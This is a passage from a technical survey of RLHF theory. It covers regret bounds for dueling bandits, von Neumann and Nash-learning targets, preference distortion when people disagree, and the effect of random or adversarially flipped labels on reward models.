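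Regret against this Borda winner grows faster than √T. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves a rate of K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for K options, even when preferences change arbitrarily between rounds. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves a rate of d^(2/3)T^(2/3) for a model with d features. Both rates match lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. Regret grows this fast because a Borda score is an average over all opponents, so the learner has to keep showing poor options to estimate it. Spending n rounds on this adds regret of order n, and the remaining estimation error adds about 1/√n in each later round. The total, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), which makes the total of order T^(2/3) too. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

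### A policy that no other policy beats

Another target is the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists if policies may randomise. For the even cycle, the von Neumann winner picks A, B and C with equal probability. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, it picks A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to data in which each pair is compared equally often would rate B and C the same, because each wins 55% of its comparisons.

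The matching measure is Saha and Krishnamurthy's best-response regret, in which the learner's policy faces its strongest opponent. The logarithmic bounds extend to a KL-regularised version of it. Wu and colleagues let two policies play a game with the value

J(π, π′) = P(π preferred to π′) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/η) KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

In the game's unique Nash equilibrium, both players use the same policy, which satisfies

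π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) e^(ηP(a preferred to π)).

This is again the exponential tilt, with a response's chance of beating the equilibrium policy in place of its reward. The regret in round t is ½ minus the lowest value of J that any opponent can force on πₜ. Greedy sampling keeps the total regret to order e^η d_E log(NT), where N and d_E are now the size and eluder dimension of a class of preference functions. As with rewards, this works because the tilt leaves every response some chance of being sampled. Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension here as well. However, the exponential factor may be much larger than e^η. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) put it at e^(9η) in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, which is about 8,100 for η = 1 and 66 million for η = 2.

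A low value of this regret is weaker evidence about people's preferences than one might expect, because the regret includes the KL penalty. For the even cycle with η = 2 and a uniform reference policy π₀, always giving A has a regret of about 0.57 per round, of which 0.55 is the penalty. The equilibrium policy used as the target can also stay closer to π₀ than the reward-based optimum does. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With η = 2, the reward-based optimum gives A 67% of the time, while the equilibrium policy gives it only 41% of the time. The same penalty has a larger effect on the equilibrium policy because winning probabilities differ by less than rewards do.

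### Bilinear preferences

A general preference model with a separate number for each pair of responses can't say anything about new responses. Lee and colleagues study a model that can:

P(a preferred to a′ | x) = σ( φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a′) ).

Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so swapping the two responses changes the sign inside σ. With two features, Θ has one unknown number, θ. If the features of A, B and C lie 120° apart on the unit circle, the value inside σ is θ sin 120° for each step around the circle, and θ ≈ 0.8 reproduces the two-in-three cycle. Adding a feature that equals 1 for every response makes the linear Bradley–Terry model a special case.

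Lee and colleagues prove that the squared estimation error bounds the loss, which gives logarithmic regret, under any strongly convex penalty and not only KL divergence. Let X be the loss of the learner's policy against its strongest opponent, and E the error in the estimate of Θ. Because Θ is antisymmetric, X is at most about E times the distance between the two policies. The penalty keeps that distance below about √(ηX), because an opponent far from the learner's policy incurs a large penalty. So, roughly, X ≤ E√(ηX), which gives X ≤ ηE².

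Their greedy learner draws one response from its current policy and the other from an exploration policy that covers every feature. Its regret is at most of order

κηd⁴(log T)²/C_min or d²√(κT/C_min),

whichever is smaller, up to a logarithm in the second case. C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the least-covered direction, and it can't exceed 1/d. There is no factor exponential in η. But with d = 50, κ = 5 and the best possible coverage, the second bound falls below ½ per round only after about four trillion rounds, even without constants.

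When Θ has low rank 2r, a learner that explores first and then commits gets regret of order κ√(ηrT)/C_min². Since 1/C_min is at least d, this bound is at least κd²√(ηrT), although Lee and colleagues describe it as free of explicit powers of d. It therefore improves on the greedy √T bound by a factor of at most √d.

### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone chooses without error, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by log 1.5, or about 0.41, and a learner that always gives A has no regret according to its value model. But the average value of A is 0.6, and that of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, so people lose 0.34 per round on average.

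A general preference model doesn't help here. It represents the 60% correctly, and the von Neumann winner is also A. The comparisons don't show that the majority barely cares while the minority cares a great deal.

Noisy choices supply some of that information. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own and prefers A with probability σ(c × the difference in value), where a larger c means more consistent choices. The 60% then often pick B, because it is nearly as good to them, while the 40% seldom pick A:

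| Consistency c | A wins | Answer with the higher fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | B |
| 5 | 38% | B |
| 10 | 44% | B |
| 20 | 53% | A |
| no errors | 60% | A |

The fit picks the wrong answer only when c is above about 16, where the majority notices a difference of 0.1 at least 83% of the time.

Even when choices are noisy, an option that badly harms a minority can still win most comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M. For M = 10 and c = 1, the option has an average value of −2.3 but still wins 51% of comparisons with doing nothing. A larger M lowers the average but barely changes the win rate, because the 30% already reject the option almost every time.

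With many features, the same ceiling limits how much each person's strength of feeling counts. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed feature differences, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights, each multiplied by the average slope of σ in that person's choices. Someone who feels five times as strongly as a person with weights of length 1 therefore has only about 1.8 times the influence. They state that the influence of users with the strongest preferences falls to zero, but their formula implies that it levels off at about 1.9 times that of the person with weights of length 1.

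### How much value can disagreement cost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the learned policy. Values lie between 0 and 1. In the example with A and B, the ratio of the two averages is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6.

Some distortion is unavoidable when each person makes one comparison. Take c = 10, and suppose 4.8% of people value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The two groups balance, so every comparison comes out 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.048, five times that of the others, but no learner can tell which answer it is. Gölz and colleagues prove that with many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

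(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

which is about 1.1 for c = 1, 2.5 for c = 5 and 5 for c = 10.

Nash learning, which looks for the equilibrium policy, achieves this bound exactly. The proof uses the fact that, for value differences u between 0 and 1, σ(cu) − ½ lies between the lines (σ(c) − ½)u and (c/4)u. The equilibrium policy beats the best policy at least half the time, and replacing each win probability with its linear bound turns this into an inequality between the two policies' average values. The distortion is the ratio of the two slopes.

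A value model without a KL constraint has a distortion of at most the square of this factor, which is 6.4 for c = 5. The factor is squared because the argument uses the linear bounds twice. For large c, the model's distortion is at least about c, which is twice the optimum. Li and colleagues found a largest reward difference of about 5 in training, which suggests that c is roughly 5, although individual people may be more consistent than a fit to their pooled choices implies.

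These ratios can be large even when the loss is small. In the example with the special answer, a distortion of five corresponds to a loss of 0.038 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. But that loss never shrinks, so regret in average value grows in proportion to T for every algorithm.

### Symmetric disagreement and known groups

The impossibility result depends on asymmetric disagreement, in which a few people care much more than the rest. If people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that the majority prefers also has the higher average reward. This is because two responses with equal average reward are equally likely to win a comparison, and raising one response's average can only raise its chance of winning.

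Aouad and colleagues' *sign estimator* uses this fact. It keeps a single value model but fits it to agree with as many choices as possible, instead of maximising the likelihood. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, the maximum-likelihood fit disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator on 8%. The improvement did not depend on the personas disagreeing symmetrically. The estimator's error shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. The estimator would also choose A in the 60–40 example, where the differences of +0.1 and −1 are far from symmetric.

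Knowing which group a person belongs to helps more. If an account's settings show this, the assistant can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. The average value is then 1, compared with 0.94 for the best single answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal distortion bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, simultaneously. The groups may overlap, so a person can be both a nurse and a beginner at programming, and each person still makes only one comparison. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with one divided by the smallest group's share of people.

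With four candidate answers and ten groups, the theorem implies that a million comparisons are enough to limit how badly the learned policy does in a group that makes up 10% of the population. At 95% confidence, no fixed policy's win rate against the learned policy in that group exceeds its loss rate by more than about 15 percentage points. Choosing which responses to compare can reduce the number of comparisons needed. With 16 candidates, comparing a response from the current policy with a random alternative lowers one factor in the sample size from 120 to 15.

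The general guarantee for a group is no better than the one for the whole population, since the group's members may disagree. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues trained on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

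### Randomly swapped labels

Feedback can also be wrong because people misread an answer, click the wrong button or lie. Random mistakes are the mildest case. If each label is swapped with probability f, a true preference probability of p becomes f + (1 − 2f)p. As long as f is below ½, the better response still wins more often, so the ranking doesn't change, but the fitted reward gaps shrink. With f = 0.3, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.37 and a gap of 5 shrinks to 0.83. Ranking close pairs also takes about six times as many labels, because the preference probability is only 0.4 times as far from ½.

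*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports this pattern in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and one small model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped. But that model's average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels swapped, and a larger model's halved with 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the smaller gap. Since a KL-penalised policy depends on η times the reward gap, a smaller gap has the same effect as a stronger penalty, so the policy learns less from the feedback.

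### An adversary with a budget

Deliberate mistakes are more harmful because an adversary can choose where to make them. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study linear dueling bandits with an adversary who sees both responses and the person's true choice, and can then reverse up to C labels. Their learner gives less weight to labels on pairs about which it is very uncertain, where a single false label would do the most damage. The regret, counting both responses, is of order

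κd√T + κdC,

and their lower bound shows that this is nearly optimal. For the logistic link, a refined version removes the exponential dependence on the reward range from the √T term but not from the term with C.

Up to about √T false labels therefore leave the rate unchanged. In a million rounds, that is 1,000 labels, or 0.1%. Each false label beyond that adds about κd to the bound, or 250 when κ = 5 and d = 50. The combined regret of the two responses is at most about 2 per round, so the bound becomes uninformative once 0.8% of the labels are false. According to Di, He and Gu's survey of earlier results, problems with a fixed, finite set of options are easier, and each false label in them adds only a constant.

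*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows only one label per trajectory, so the learner can't deliberately repeat a query to outvote a false label.

### Several imperfect sources

Developers often combine labels from several annotators, experts and automatic judges. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that M sources label every comparison. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, but the absolute differences add up to at most ω over T rounds. Regret here is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating a fixed reference policy.

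Ignoring factors that depend on the number of features, the algorithm's regret is of order √(T/M) + ω when there are no unknown transitions to learn. The lower bound is the larger of these two terms. Averaging over sources reduces the first term, which comes from noise. The second comes from bias, and adding sources doesn't reduce it if they may all be biased in the same direction. In the proof of the lower bound, every source answers at random on exactly the comparisons that would reveal the better action.

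With four sources and a million rounds, √(T/M) is 500, so bias doesn't affect the rate as long as each source is off by at most 0.05 percentage points per comparison on average. If a source is always off by 5 percentage points, ω is 50,000, and the guarantee only limits the loss to about 0.05 per round, however many sources there are.

The budget therefore describes lasting disagreement poorly, although Shi and colleagues give annotators with different tastes in length and style as an example. A rater whose taste differs permanently on some share of comparisons uses up the budget ω in proportion to T. The model fits temporary faults better, such as annotators who misunderstand their instructions for the first week.

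Shi and colleagues also show that a learner that ignores the problem, pooling all labels and allowing only for random noise, can have regret of order ω√T. With ω = 100, that is 100,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 600 for their algorithm, which gives less weight to comparisons on which plausible reward functions still differ. Their algorithm needs an upper limit for ω in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher. In conversations, learning how users respond adds further regret, which extra sources don't reduce because they all label the same conversations.

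### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Developers usually judge a value model by its average error on comparisons like those it was trained on. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low average error doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy will have low regret. For any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a value model has that error and a policy optimised for that model still has high regret.

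As with the lucky win in a fixed dataset, the average error can be small even when the error is large on a rare response that the policy then chooses every time. The result describes the worst case when the data come from a fixed distribution that the policy can leave. For a given distribution, a small enough average error still guarantees low regret. For example, if the rarest response makes up one in 1,000 of the data, an average error below 0.00005 means that every response's predicted reward is accurate to within 0.05, so the regret is below 0.1.

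If the learner could represent the true reward, more data would eventually bring the error that low. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where no amount of data does, because people disagree. With c = 10 and three answers, one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. If A and B each make up only one in 25,000 of the responses compared, almost all comparisons involve C, which nearly always wins. B beats C in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons between them, because of the few people who prefer B, and A beats C in 2.2, so the fit gives B a higher reward than A.

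This value model predicts nearly every comparison in the data well. But if the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, and the KL limit allows the learner to choose freely between A and B, the learner chooses B. The average value of B is 0.0002, while that of A is 0.1. In general, the distortion of a value model with a KL constraint can grow exponentially with c. Nash learning keeps the optimal distortion bound because it compares A with B directly.

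The failure requires a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. In this example, an online learner that compared responses from its own policy would soon find that people prefer A to B 73% of the time. By contrast, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in simple control tasks that learned rewards can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*).

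### The case for keeping a value model

Value models have far fewer unknowns than more general preference models. For 16 candidate responses to a prompt, a value model has to learn 15 reward differences, while a general preference model has to learn 120 probabilities. With 50 features, a linear value model has 50 weights and an unrestricted bilinear model has 1,225. A learner with limited labels may therefore do better with a slightly wrong value model, because it can estimate that model more accurately than a correct one with many more unknowns.

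A latent reward also identifies a best response, and regret then measures how much value people lose by not getting it. A von Neumann winner may have to choose at random among answers to the same question, and its only guarantee is that no other policy beats it on average. An assistant that gave different medical advice on different days to balance a cycle in people's preferences would be hard to defend.

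The value model probably fits well enough in many cases. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary value model agreed with the average preference on 88% of comparisons, even though the personas differed. The evidence for cycles that Lee and colleagues cite comes from psychology experiments published in 1954 and 1969, which did not involve chatbot answers. A developer can also easily check for cycles by collecting direct comparisons for a sample of triples and testing whether the fitted rewards predict all three results.

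Some apparent failures depend on how one averages preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups, where the average log-odds favour the first group but the fitted rewards favour the second. The conflict comes from a single pair that people decide 98 to 2, because such a lopsided result counts heavily in log-odds. If we weight pairs by how often the base model produces them, the first group wins only 48% of the comparisons between groups, and the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces that figure exactly.

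Replacing the value model can fix cycles, but not false labels or a majority that hardly cares. Those problems call for different data that a value model can also use, such as the judgements Whitfill and Slocum collected of how much people would pay, or information about which group a person belongs to.
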